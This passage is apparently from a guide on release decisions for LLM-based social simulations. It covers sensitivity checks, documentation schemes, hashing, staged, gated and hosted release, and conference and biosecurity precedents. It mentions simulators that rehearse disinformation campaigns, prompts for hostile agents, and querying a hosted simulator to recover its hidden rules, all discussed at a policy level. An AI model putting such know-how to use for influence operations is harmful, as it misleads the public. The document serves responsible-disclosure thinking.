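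The other measure concerns premature disclosures, which are those a user makes while the gate for them is closed. If the gates describe real people, premature disclosures should be rarer in real conversations than in ones where the chatbot's behaviour comes in a random order. The team shuffled the labels on the chatbot's replies within each conversation, 200 times for each version of the rule. They then measured how far the real figure lay from the shuffled ones in standard deviations (the typical spread of the shuffled figures). The last column of the table adds an invented case in which a user at gate 3 receives one bland reply and then admits a feeling.

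| Effect of a bland reply | Distance from the shuffled conversations | The invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Back to gate 1 (the team's rule) | 19.8 standard deviations | Premature |
| Back one gate | 19.7 | Not premature |
| Back only after two bland replies in a row | 9.4 | Not premature |
| No effect | 2.8 | Not premature |

If the team had withheld this rule, readers with the transcripts and labels could still have checked the main endpoint exactly, but not the timing result, because its strength ranges from overwhelming to modest depending on the rule.

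The replay tests only how the rule affects scoring. The same rule also governed the artificial conversations on which the team trained the simulated user, and a user trained under another rule might behave differently. Liu, He and colleagues write that the training results are insensitive to the rule, but they have shown this only for scoring. To test the rule's effect on training, they would have to generate the conversations again and retrain the model.

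A second experiment in the same study had similarly uneven effects. The simulated user is meant to help rank 12 chatbots. When the team trained it without the statements that explain each persona's gates, no chatbot's score changed detectably, but the ranking shifted by up to three places, compared with at most one when only the random seed changed. Replacing the trained user with a prompted general-purpose model, GPT-5.1, raised every score significantly, by about half a point on average, but moved no chatbot more than two places. Readers may therefore need different components to check the ranking than to check the scores.

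An author can run a similar test before deciding what to withhold. The author lists the paper's main claims, replaces the sensitive rule with plausible alternatives, and checks which claims change. If the rule affects only the scoring, the test requires no new simulations.

### How much format and interaction can matter

Some influential choices don't look like rules. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of persona format across four families of language model. In their first experiment, two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, choosing at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 points and the other gets none. Every agent has the same persona, a strategic player who wants the highest long-term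 payoff, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. They ran each condition 30 times.

With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when the persona was written as a paragraph and in 23.0 per cent when it was written as a list, a drop of 75.2 percentage points. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The slight differences in wording between the paragraph and the list probably don't explain the drop, because the list and the table use almost identical phrases and GPT-5.2's cooperation rate was still 74 points higher with the table.

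Testing one agent alone would not have predicted these results. Ye and colleagues also had each model play against simple fixed strategies, such as always cooperating. In those games, changing GPT-5.2's persona from a paragraph to a list shifted its cooperation by an average of 27 points, and changing it to a table shifted it by 59. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, the list's effect rose to 75 points and the table's fell to 1. A reader who has the prompts but not the rules of interaction may therefore misjudge which prompts matter.

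Their program also records an action as "defect" if it still can't interpret a model's reply after one retry. Many authors would leave this rule out, and a reader who didn't know about it could mistake a badly formatted reply for a hostile choice.

The second experiment placed 100 agents with fixed views about AI regulation on a social network for 15 rounds. With GPT-5.2, agents took the same kind of action in 99.7 per cent of cases when their personas were rewritten from bullet points into prose. But they replied to or reposted agents with different views 5.15 percentage points more often, and a measure of how strongly agents favour others with the same view (0 is chance and 1 is exclusive) fell by 0.194.

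Ye and colleagues also varied several numerical settings. Raising the chance that an agent is active in a round from 0.3 to 0.5 significantly strengthened the echo chambers with all four models. Doubling the agents' memory from two rounds to four did so with three of them. Showing agents up to ten posts instead of five had small effects or none. In this simulator, readers would lose little if the number of posts were withheld, but they would need the activity rate to judge how strong the echo chambers are. Ye and colleagues caution that these patterns may not hold in other simulations, so an author can't assume that the number of posts is unimportant elsewhere.

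### What ODD and EASE ask authors to record

Before anyone can judge what is lost by withholding a setting, someone has to write the setting down. ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details) is the standard format for describing agent-based models. Grimm, Railsback and colleagues (2020) set out the current version in *The ODD protocol for describing agent-based and other simulation models* and argue that it could be used for any type of simulation. The format has seven elements, which are applied to the rumour example in the table.

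| Element | What the author records | In the rumour example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and patterns | What the model is for, and which patterns it should reproduce | To show how one threshold changes the spread of a rumour |
| State variables and scales | What describes the agents and their world, and how long a step is | Who believes the rumour; one step is one round of posts |
| Process overview and scheduling | What happens in a step, and in what order | Believers post, then beliefs change |
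| Design concepts | The ideas behind the model, such as what agents can perceive and where chance enters | Everyone sees every post; nothing is random |
| Initialization | The state at the start | Only Ada believes; Ben's threshold is 1 and Cleo's is 2 |
| Input data | Outside data that the model reads during a run | None |
| Submodels | Every process in full detail | The threshold rule |

Most of what an author might withhold belongs under the last three elements. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in the supplement *Summary ODD*, recommend always writing the full description first, ideally having others read and evaluate it, and only then summarising it for publication. They recommend this because full descriptions are long, but the same order suits an author who plans to publish only part of the description, because reviewers can then see the full version.

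ODD has no terms for several things that determine how a language-model agent behaves. *ODD+LLM* lists how the program assembles the prompt, writes memories into it and interprets the reply, and when it tries again. It reviews 28 papers, none of which fully specified the main call to the model, and proposes adding five blocks to ODD for this information.

Sarangi and colleagues use a scheme called EASE, designed for language models from the start, which divides a simulator into environment, agents, engine and evaluation. For the agents, researchers record the model, fixed instructions, persona, memory and reasoning procedure. For the engine, they record whether agents act in turn or together, how many actions each may take and which agents are active, so the limit of 12 actions would have its own entry. The evaluation part covers the scenario, any questions put to agents during a run and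 the later analysis. In a separate study record, researchers state what varied, what stayed fixed and which measurements count as evidence for each hypothesis. Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that a complete record can still describe a bad experiment, such as one whose prompts give away the desired outcome.

Either scheme can also serve as a checklist for a partial release if the author marks each entry as published, withheld or never recorded. Readers of the IO Factory paper have no such list, which is one reason they can't tell whether a missing detail was withheld deliberately or left out by mistake.

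### What to publish instead of exact values

A range is the simplest substitute for an exact number. Suppose an author publishes the rumour simulation but says only that Ben's threshold is 1 or 2. A reader who runs both cases will get three believers in one case and a single believer in the other. This shows that the result depends on the withheld number, but it can't confirm the reported result. If every value in a range gives the same result, readers can check the conclusion without knowing the true value, and the author could publish an arbitrary value from the range instead. In either case, readers can't verify that the range contains the true value.

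Readers learn more from sensitivity results because the author does the runs. For a withheld rate, the author could report the outcome at half the rate, at the rate itself and at double the rate, without stating the rate. Readers can then see whether the conclusion depends on the exact value within that range, though they have to trust the author's figures. The results don't cover values outside the range or changes to two settings at once. They may also help an attacker by revealing which setting has the most effect.

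Such tests have been rare. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, found that no existing simulation of this kind had done the necessary sensitivity analysis and that most relied on a single run. They blame the high cost of running language models. Ye and colleagues have since proposed an audit card on which, before looking at the results, researchers state the claim and what would count as preserving it. Their own audit of the echo-chamber experiment shows why that criterion matters. They could measure how much the outcome changed, but this did not settle whether the result still counted as an echo chamber, so their verdict was "inconclusive".

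An author can also publish the complete simulator with a harmless scenario, such as a campaign to encourage hand-washing instead of one that spreads distrust. Others can then repeat that run, check the code for errors and confirm that the method can produce the kind of effect reported. They can't confirm that the withheld scenario produced the published numbers, and the fictional versions of SocioHack's settings showed that changing the scenario can alter results. The substitution helps prevent misuse only if the sensitive part, such as a set of hostile prompts, is missing from the release and hard to rebuild. It doesn't help if a user can restore the harmful version by changing one line that names the topic.

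A cryptographic hash lets an author commit to a file without showing it. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into a 64-character string, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string. The author publishes the string with the paper and withholds the file. An auditor who later receives the file can compute its hash and compare it with the published string. A match proves that the author had exactly this file when the string was published.

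A published hash doesn't prove that the withheld file produced the results, that the file is complete or that the simulation is sound. An author could hash a configuration that was never run. An auditor has to run the simulation to connect the file to the results, so the author should hash the code, configuration, seeds and logs together and name the exact version of the language model. If the model's developer has withdrawn that version, the auditor can check only whether the files are consistent with each other and with the paper.

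A hash can also reveal what was withheld when the item has few possible values. If it is a whole-number threshold from 1 to 10, for example, anyone can hash all ten numbers and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this, provided the author keeps the string secret until the audit. A shortened hash can't reliably show that a file is the original. *ODAR* identifies its prompts by hashes but prints only four characters of each. That is enough to tell two versions apart, which seems to be the purpose, but four hexadecimal characters allow only 65,536 combinations, so a computer could quickly produce a different prompt that matches.

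The author must also hash the saved file, not a fresh copy generated later. Liu, He and colleagues warn that a careless program can write the same persona's instructions in a different order on each run, without changing their meaning or producing an error message. The two copies would have different hashes, so an honest author would appear to have altered the file. An author who loses the original cannot recover it from the published hash, and so has nothing to show an auditor.

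## Choosing a form of release between open and closed

Readers can learn something about a withheld file from a hash or a harmless substitute scenario, but the author still has to decide who may have the file. The options range from a public download to no release, and one project can use several for different components. They differ partly in how much ongoing work they require. A public archive needs almost nothing from the author after the upload, whereas a hosted simulator or an application process needs staff for as long as it exists.

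### Full release

The author puts the code, prompts, rules and data in a public archive, as Orlando and colleagues did with the code for their simulated campaign. Nobody has to ask permission, so a student with no connections gets the same files as a professor. The simulator can also remain available after the team's funding ends.

Full release protects nothing. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but an author can hardly enforce it without knowing who downloaded the files. Full release can also expose more than the author intended, for example when an earlier version of the archive still contains a file of real personas. An author who later deletes that file cannot recall the copies already downloaded.

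### An abstract version: CyberBattleSim

An author can instead publish a working simulator without the detail an attacker would need. The author does this work before publication, and nobody has to run anything afterwards. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) announced one such simulator, CyberBattleSim, and its source code. The simulator represents an office network in which an attacker already controls one computer and tries to take over others. Its agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. CyberBattleSim defines a vulnerability only by a condition that determines where it exists, the probability that an attack succeeds, and an outcome such as a leaked password. It runs no malicious code, so a user can't extract any.

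Microsoft argued that the simulation is too abstract to be applied directly to real systems, which provides "a safeguard against potential nefarious use" of the agents trained in it. This claim covers only direct application, and it conflicts somewhat with the rest of the announcement. Microsoft hoped the abstractions would help researchers understand how such agents would behave in actual company networks, which requires some resemblance to those networks. It also named realism as an area for improvement and invited others to address the simplifications, though doing so would weaken the safeguard.

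The later work on CyberBattleSim described here has mostly gone in other directions. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) added defenders that learn and trained them together with attackers. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) found a persistent "reality gap" for agents trained in CyberBattleSim. In *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, Saika, Du and Piplai (2026) moved attack agents from one simulator to others, including CyberBattleSim, without retraining them, but left direct use on realistic copies of networks as an open challenge.

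The safeguard therefore seems to have worked for five years, although this evidence comes from researchers and nobody knows what attackers have tried. It is also unclear how much the abstraction contributed, because the survey also reports a reality gap for another simulator, CybORG++.

Abstraction can make a simulation less useful to defenders as well as attackers. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024) trained agents to restore a simulated control system after an attack. It warns that even small differences between a simulator and a real system can cause problems, and that deliberate simplification, for security or other reasons, makes these problems worse. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) considers high-fidelity network simulation feasible and preferable. If other researchers follow that advice and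 publish what they build, releasing an abstract version will offer little protection, because attackers can download something more realistic.

An abstract version of a social simulator could replace free text with fixed commands, and fitted thresholds with invented ones. But if the paper's main claim is about what agents write, researchers can't use the abstract version to test it.

### Delayed and staged release: GPT-2

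Delay suits a component that is dangerous only for a limited time. If a scenario describes a flaw in a platform's moderation, the author can withhold the scenario until the platform has fixed the flaw. Other researchers have to wait, and the delay becomes permanent if the platform never fixes the flaw or the author forgets to publish the scenario. In a staged release, the author publishes a weaker version first and watches what people do with it before publishing a stronger one.

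OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared that people would use the larger versions for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Versions with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) tended to write coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI released the smallest first.

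| Month in 2019 | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| February | The version with 124 million parameters |
| May | The version with 355 million, and sample texts from all four versions to help people study detection and bias |
| August | The version with 774 million |
| November | The full model, with 1.5 billion |

Meanwhile, four American institutions studied the larger versions under non-commercial legal agreements, through a secure interface, or both. Cornell University examined how people respond to machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute examined use by extremists. The universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection. The Cornell team found that machine-written text became harder for people to recognise as the models grew, but by less with each increase in size. This suggested that the next stage would add less risk than its size alone might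 lead one to expect.

OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found discussion of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, but no direct misuse. The people discussing it showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attribute their interest to press coverage of the first release, so OpenAI's announcement that it was withholding a dangerous model may have attracted them. Several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but the monitoring could reveal little about state agencies and other skilled groups, which don't plan on public forums.

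The staged release of GPT-2 "sparked debate among some", according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), while others still recommend the method. Some students responded by replicating GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, decided against publishing his version after discussions with other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) warns that auditors with early access may fear losing it if they share unflattering results, and proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets access.

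By the final stage, Solaiman and colleagues had concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the model from what OpenAI had already published. It is unknown whether the nine-month delay prevented any harm, because the monitoring would have found little misuse either if the delay had worked or if the model had never been very useful to attackers.

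The stages of GPT-2's release were easy to define because the model came in four sizes. Simulators are harder to divide by size because a version with 100 agents uses the same prompts as one with 10,000, so releasing the small version first would publish the most sensitive text immediately. An author can instead release the components in stages, starting with the rules, then the prompts for ordinary users, and finally, if at all, the prompts for hostile agents.

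### A hosted simulator

The author can keep the program on a server and let users submit scenarios and receive results. This keeps the code, prompts and personas private, provided the output doesn't quote them. The host can also see what users submit, which gives some evidence of attempted misuse and lets the host block accounts.

Hosting offers much less protection against rehearsing a campaign. A campaigner who wants to know which of two messages will spread further can test both on a hosted simulator without having the program. To prevent this, the host would have to restrict what users can test, for example to a fixed list of harmless messages.

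The results of a hosted simulation can also reveal its rules, and more easily than a published chart does, because the user chooses the starting conditions. Suppose a hosted version of the rumour simulation hides its thresholds but lists the believers after one step, and everyone's threshold is a whole number of at least 1. A user starts with Ada as the only believer, and Ben joins but Cleo does not. Ben's threshold must be 1 and Cleo's must be higher. The user then starts with Ada and Ben, and Cleo joins, so her threshold is 2, and the user has recovered both numbers in two queries. Recovering the rules of a large simulator with random results would take far more queries, so limiting queries per user helps, as does returning averages instead of individual outcomes.

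The host has to pay for the server, the language model and someone to answer complaints, and all access ends when the money runs out. Users also can't inspect what produces the results. Luo and colleagues criticize companies that sell simulated audiences for this, as their proprietary agents come with limited support for calibration or estimates of uncertainty. A host can also lose control of the files. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before releasing the model's weights, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* records that the weights leaked 12 days later.

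### Gated access: the bank of 1,052 people

Under gated access, a university, an archive or a committee checks who applicants are and what they plan to do. Approved users accept conditions and then receive the files or broad use of them. This suits material that researchers have to examine directly but that could hurt someone if made public.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. Each agent is a language model given one person's whole transcript and told to imitate that person. On questions from a long-running national survey, the agents matched people's answers 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics reached 71 per cent, so anyone can build a rougher version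 from ordinary demographic facts.

The transcripts are therefore sensitive mainly because of what they reveal about the participants. The team replaced names with pseudonyms but told participants that complete anonymity "remains challenging". Shortening the transcripts would not solve the problem. In a test with 100 participants, the agents still reached 79 per cent after the team removed four-fifths of each interview at random, but the remaining fifth may still be enough to identify someone.

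In 2024, Park and colleagues announced two tiers of access. Anyone could get aggregated responses on fixed tasks such as the survey, and researchers who passed a review could get individual responses on open tasks. The conditions included usage audits, a ban on commercial use and the right of participants to withdraw. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, confirmed that the agents were not for public use and that researchers had to apply and give strict assurances. The latest revision of the paper, which has a new title and tests a model from September 2026, describes the following arrangement.

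| Material | Who can have it |
|---|---|
| Code, survey questions and aggregate results | Anyone |
| Each person's de-identified answers to the fixed surveys and experiments, the simulations' answers to them, individual scores and demographic details | Researchers, for academic use, through a data access process |
| The interviews and the simulations built from them | Not released publicly |

The revised statement on access no longer mentions open tasks, so outside researchers may get less than the 2024 version suggested. They can use the individual answers to check the published accuracy figures, and the open code to build agents from their own interviews. But without the transcripts or the simulations, they can't ask the original 1,052 agents new questions.

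Restricting access also lets the team make two promises to participants that would mean little if thousands of strangers had copies of the data. For 25 years after the study, participants can ask for their data to be removed. The team also promised to reassess the privacy risks as models become better at inferring things about people.

Gated access fails when an approved user passes on the files, or when someone who intends misuse has respectable credentials, as a government department would. The people who control access may also develop conflicts of interest. Park and two colleagues have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour. They declare this in the paper and state that Stanford holds all the data, which the consent terms restrict to academic research. If researchers on any project had such a company and also decided on applications for access,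 a rejected applicant might suspect a commercial motive. A committee with outside members would reduce that suspicion.

### Access for reviewers or one outside replicator

If the only reason to share a component is to let someone check the result, one trusted person may be enough. A journal editor can pass the material to reviewers in confidence, or an independent laboratory can run the simulation and publish a short report. Very few people then see the sensitive files. Everyone else has to trust the report, and nobody can build on the component.

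The check is worth little if the author picks a friendly replicator. Luo and colleagues argue that whoever commissions a simulation should not control its validation, so the editor or funder should choose the replicator. The replicator may also lack the time or equipment to do more than read the files. Repeating all of Orlando and colleagues' runs would take about two months on one machine, and few people would do that unpaid. An author who relies on this form of release should budget for the replication and state whether the replicator ran the simulator or only inspected it.

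### No release

The author can describe a component in general terms without sharing it with anyone. This prevents direct copying, but the component could still be stolen, and a coding agent may be able to rebuild it from the rest of the paper. Withholding the component also prevents independent checks of the results that depend on it. This usually matters little for a connector, because a closed simulation doesn't need one.

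If a component is not released at all, someone must store the file unless the author deletes it. Deletion offers the most protection, but the author can then never release the component or use it to defend the paper in an audit. Leaving a sealed copy with the university's research office keeps both options open, as long as participants have not asked for their data to be erased.

### Why withholding is easier to revisit, and when to release anyway

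An author can't get the copies back after publishing a file, so there is value in withholding it at first and deciding later whether to publish. How much value depends on what the author is likely to learn in the meantime.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a component has an 80 per cent chance of being harmless and bringing benefits of 10 units a year for five years, and a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of net harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = 20. If the author waits a year, learns which case is true and publishes only if the component is harmless, four years of benefits remain and the expected value is 0.8 × 40 = 32. If the author waits a year, learns nothing and publishes anyway, the expected value is 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 100 = 12.

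Waiting is therefore worth 12 units more than publishing now if the question is settled within the year, and 8 units less if it is not. If q is the chance that it is settled, waiting is better when 32q + 12(1 − q) > 20, or q > 0.4. An author who withholds a file and moves on to another project has little chance of learning anything. OpenAI's delay was more defensible because four institutions were studying the model in the meantime.

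Some losses from withholding are also permanent. A detection system that arrives after an election can't protect it, and a simulator that nobody maintains may no longer run by the time its author decides to share it.

Gated access burdens some people more than others. OpenAI's agreements with its partners required what Solaiman and colleagues call "extensive negotiation", which independent researchers, unlike institutions with lawyers, usually can't manage. The partners were all in the United States, while the students who replicated GPT-2 worked independently. Access "for academic use" can also exclude journalists, campaign groups and the communities being simulated, who may have the best reason to check the simulation. An author can reduce this exclusion by accepting a track record or a reference in place of an institutional address. OpenAI published a generic version of its agreement,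 which saves others some of the legal work.

Someone also has to read the applications. If 100 arrive in a year and each takes five hours to check, the work takes up nearly a third of a full-time job, and research grants seldom pay for it after the project ends. If nobody does the work, requests go unanswered and no one gets access, even though the author promised it in the paper. An author who can't pay for reviews should give the material to an archive that can, or choose a form of release that needs no staff.

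### Matching the form to the component

No standard procedure exists for simulations. The steps below are a suggestion that combines the judgments about components with the experience of these releases.

1. Divide the project into files that can go to different people. Check each open file for closed material, since logs often quote prompts and personas.
2. For each component, start from full release and write down the specific misuse that counts against it. If there is none, release the component.
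3. Choose the most open form that prevents the misuse. An abstract version is enough if the danger lies in detail that the main claim doesn't need, and a delay is enough if the danger will end. Hosting works if users need only results and the results themselves are safe. If researchers need the file itself, use a gate. If they need only assurance that the result is correct, use an outside replicator, and if they need neither, withhold the file.
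4. Test the release as a whole by asking someone to recover the closed parts from the open ones.
5. Name the person who will run each gate or server, the source of the money, and what happens when it runs out. If nobody can run the chosen form, return to the third step.

Suppose a team has simulated the spread of rumours about a city's tap water. It interviewed 200 residents to build the personas and wrote a connector for a later experiment on a real platform.

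| Component | Form of release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and invented update rules | Full release | They reveal nothing about real people, and every reader needs them |
| Personas based on the interviews | Gated access, with invented personas in the open version | They could identify residents |
| Belief-change rates fitted to a private survey | An outside replicator, with invented rates in the open version | They could show a campaigner which group to target |
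| Scenario describing a real gap in the city's warning system | Release after the repair | The danger ends when the city closes the gap |
| Prompts for the hostile agents | Reviewers only | They would work on real accounts |
| Connector | No release | No published result depends on it |

Anyone can download and run this simulator from the day of publication, but only with invented people and rates. The team should check whether its main result also appears in this open version and report any difference.

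### Events that should reopen the decision

Luo and colleagues want developers to keep updating their reports on how a simulation was built and used, because new uses bring new problems. Decisions about release also need updating, because later events can justify more openness or less. Once a component is public, however, its author can restrict only later versions.

| Event | What to reconsider |
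|---|---|
| Someone publishes an equivalent component | Releasing the withheld one, since secrecy now protects little |
| The institution repairs the weakness in a scenario | Releasing the scenario and its logs |
| Someone misuses the simulator or a similar one | Warning those affected, suspending access and delaying later stages |
| Withheld files leak | Whether the gate still serves a purpose; for personas, telling the participants comes first |
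| A test shows that the simulator predicts real people well | Restricting the fitted rules and scores in the next version |
| A much better language model appears | Testing again whether it can identify participants or rebuild withheld parts |
| A participant withdraws consent | Removing that person's data and asking approved users to delete their copies |
| The money for a gate or server runs out, or its operator gains a commercial interest | Moving the material to another host |

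Solaiman and colleagues wrote that examples of misuse would affect the timing of OpenAI's releases and require the company to alert those affected. They left open how such warnings should work, so an author should decide in advance whom to contact. Many events that should prompt a review happen without anyone telling the author. Reviewing the decision on a fixed date, perhaps once a year, lets the author catch events they missed and requires them to justify continuing to withhold.

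## The rules and customs that bear on the decision

An author who has chosen a form of release may still have to satisfy a conference, a funder or an employer. Some of their rules are binding, and an author who ignores them loses the publication or the grant, but much of the rest is advice. Conferences wrote their rules with trained models, datasets and attack software in mind, so authors have to work out how the rules apply to a simulator's prompts, transition rules and logs.

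### NeurIPS: explaining a risky release

NeurIPS is one of the largest conferences in machine learning. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects any paper without one before review. In Question 11, authors state whether their paper describes "safeguards that have been put in place for responsible release of data or models" with a high risk of misuse. Examples of such data and models are pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Suitable safeguards include usage guidelines, restrictions on access and safety filters.

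Authors answer "yes", "no" or "N/A" and may add a sentence or two of justification. A "yes" should point to the relevant part of the paper, as *JudgmentBench* (2026) does by naming an appendix. "N/A" means the paper poses no such risk, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) says of its simulated data and prompts. "No" is acceptable with a good reason, and NeurIPS tells authors that neither "no" nor "N/A" is generally grounds for rejection. Authors must therefore answer the question, but can do so without adopting any safeguards.

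The question fits simulators poorly. Personas built from social media posts are scraped data, but a phase gate or a prompt for hostile agents is neither a dataset nor a model of the kind in the examples. An author could release such prompts and answer "N/A" without technically breaking the rule. Question 10 is harder to avoid because it covers possible negative effects on society, including disinformation and fake profiles. The conference's code of ethics also calls on researchers to disclose whether their approach could be used to influence political processes.

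The code has more force than the checklist. Reviewers can flag a paper for possible violations, and ethics reviewers then comment on it. Ethics reviewers can't reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, whatever its scientific quality. Penalties for violations include withdrawing a paper's published status and informing the authors' institutions.

NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, but requires some reasonable way to reproduce or verify the results. Access to a hosted model can be enough, which suggests that access to a hosted simulator might be too. A paper can't be rejected merely for lacking code unless the code is central to its contribution. This exception could apply to many of these papers, because their contribution is the simulator itself.

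### USENIX Security: explaining what is withheld

USENIX, an association for computing research, runs one of the leading conferences on computer security. Authors who submit papers to it have to justify withholding a component, whereas NeurIPS mainly asks authors to justify releasing one. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) contains the rules for the 2027 conference, whose first submissions were due in August 2026. Every paper must have an Open Science appendix, in which the authors either tell reviewers how to get the artifacts (the code, data, scripts and other material needed to evaluate the main contributions) or explain why they can't provide them. Acceptable reasons for not publishing an artifact include licensing restrictions, "adversarial risk" and harm to the people studied.

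Authors who withhold an artifact from the public should still submit it to the reviewers if they can, and the reviewers must keep it confidential. Someone who wants to withhold the prompts for a hostile team would therefore normally have to show them to the committee. If an artifact can be made public, the paper's acceptance depends on the artifact being published.

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) set stricter ethics rules for the 2026 conference. Authors had to add a second appendix that identified everyone the research might affect, described the possible harms and what the team had done about them, and explained the decisions to do the research and to publish it. According to the guidelines, the most ethical choice is sometimes not to publish finished research. For 2027, the ethics appendix is strongly encouraged but no longer mandatory. Reviewers still assess the ethics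 of every paper and may reject it on those grounds.

The accepted reasons for withholding also changed slightly. The 2026 rules gave the example of preventing attackers from using a method "before defenses are deployed", which implies that the author will publish once defences are in place. The 2027 rules mention adversarial risk without any time limit. The new wording suits a simulator that finds persuasive messages, because defences against those messages may never be deployed. Both lists are only examples, so the organisers may not have intended to change the policy.

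In its 2026 call for artifacts, USENIX expected authors who could not share everything to publish the rest, so one sensitive component would not justify withholding the others. It said it would reject accepted papers that withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason. Under USENIX's *Submission instructions*, reviewers judge whether the reason is good enough. The 2026 template of ACM CCS, another major security conference, also requires an explicit justification for every artifact that authors can't share. The IO Factory paper of August 2026 contains no link to code and no reason for its omissions, so it would need at least a new appendix before submission to either conference.

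### The H5N1 papers

The nearest precedent for publishing a finding without its method comes from virology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Scientists and health officials with a legitimate need would get them privately.

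The board's advice is not binding, and some scientists have said they would have published against it. Both points come from *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, a review by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues of how other fields handle dangerous information.

In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's. The revisions and new data made the work look less dangerous than the board had feared. Fouchier's ferrets, for example, had not died when they caught the virus through the air. The benefits also looked larger, because laboratories that monitor bird flu could watch for the same mutations. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Wasil and colleagues leave out the reversal and say the papers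 were published after a voluntary moratorium on such experiments ended, but the moratorium lasted until January 2013.

The plan for private sharing had failed before the second vote. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that redaction was not workable for these two papers. Health authorities needed the information urgently, and nobody could quickly settle who would hold the details, who could see them, or under what conditions. Export controls can also make such arrangements harder. Wasil and colleagues explain that these controls generally exempt basic research and information in the public domain. Details shared only among approved scientists may lose that exemption, so sending them abroad could require a licence even where publishing them openly would not.

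The H5N1 case shows that restricted access is very hard to set up after a paper is finished and people are waiting for it, not that it can't work. Wasil and colleagues also describe scientists who discovered a new form of a lethal nerve toxin, omitted its genetic sequence from their first publication, and shared the sequence with colleagues who were working on an antitoxin. That was easier to arrange because only a few people needed the information, and the scientists knew what those people would do with it. Most simulations resemble the toxin case because few people urgently need a simulator's hostile prompts, and the author has time to arrange access before submitting the paper.

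### US biological research policy in 2026

In May 2024 the White House published a policy requiring federally funded institutions to review certain experiments on dangerous pathogens and toxins before starting them. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. He also ordered a pause in federal funding for what the order calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. Officials missed the deadline and had still not issued a replacement when 2026 began. Anyone working with pathogens should therefore ask the funding agency which rules it currently applies.

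The 2024 policy encourages institutions to oversee computational work that could directly enable someone to design a dangerous pathogen or toxin, but does not require it. The 2025 order concerns research on infectious agents and toxins themselves. Neither would normally cover a simulation of how people pass on a disease, and they certainly would not cover a simulation of how people pass on a rumour.

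### What AI laboratories could borrow

Wasil and colleagues drew on biology, computer security and nuclear technology to make three proposals for companies trying to build AI as capable as people. The proposals are not binding, and all three would need changes to suit a university team with a simulator.

One proposal is for a company to set up an internal review board with at least one member each from its technical safety, governance and security teams. Before a major release, the board would recommend publishing, withholding or publishing with some details removed. Each company would decide whether the recommendation was binding. The proposal is modelled partly on the biosecurity board in the H5N1 case and has a similar weakness, because a company's leaders could ignore the advice. Board members might also fear retaliation if they opposed a release their employer wanted. A university could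 set up a similar board, but few simulation teams have separate safety, governance and security staff to sit on it.

Wasil and colleagues would also have researchers fill in a questionnaire about possible misuse, effects on competition between companies, and alternatives to full disclosure. As part of their evidence, they cite the use of checklists in surgery, which has reduced fatal complications. The comparison is not very close, because an author can't check a guess about what a propaganda office will do the way a surgical team can check that it has counted the instruments. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may treat the questionnaire as a formality or use it to rationalise a decision they have already made.

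Their third proposal, responsive release, addresses scientists' fear of losing credit for a discovery. Researchers write up a sensitive finding and store it in a timestamped, encrypted archive with a statement of why they are withholding it. They publish when another team publishes something sufficiently similar, or may do so after a set period. A cryptographic hash lets them prove later that they made the discovery first, as Robert Hooke did in the seventeenth century by publishing his law of springs as an anagram.

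Responsive release suits simulations fairly well, because an equivalent publication removes much of the reason for secrecy. But if every team followed the rule, none would publish before the time limit. And although the archive proves who had the finding first, much of the credit may still go to the team that published it.

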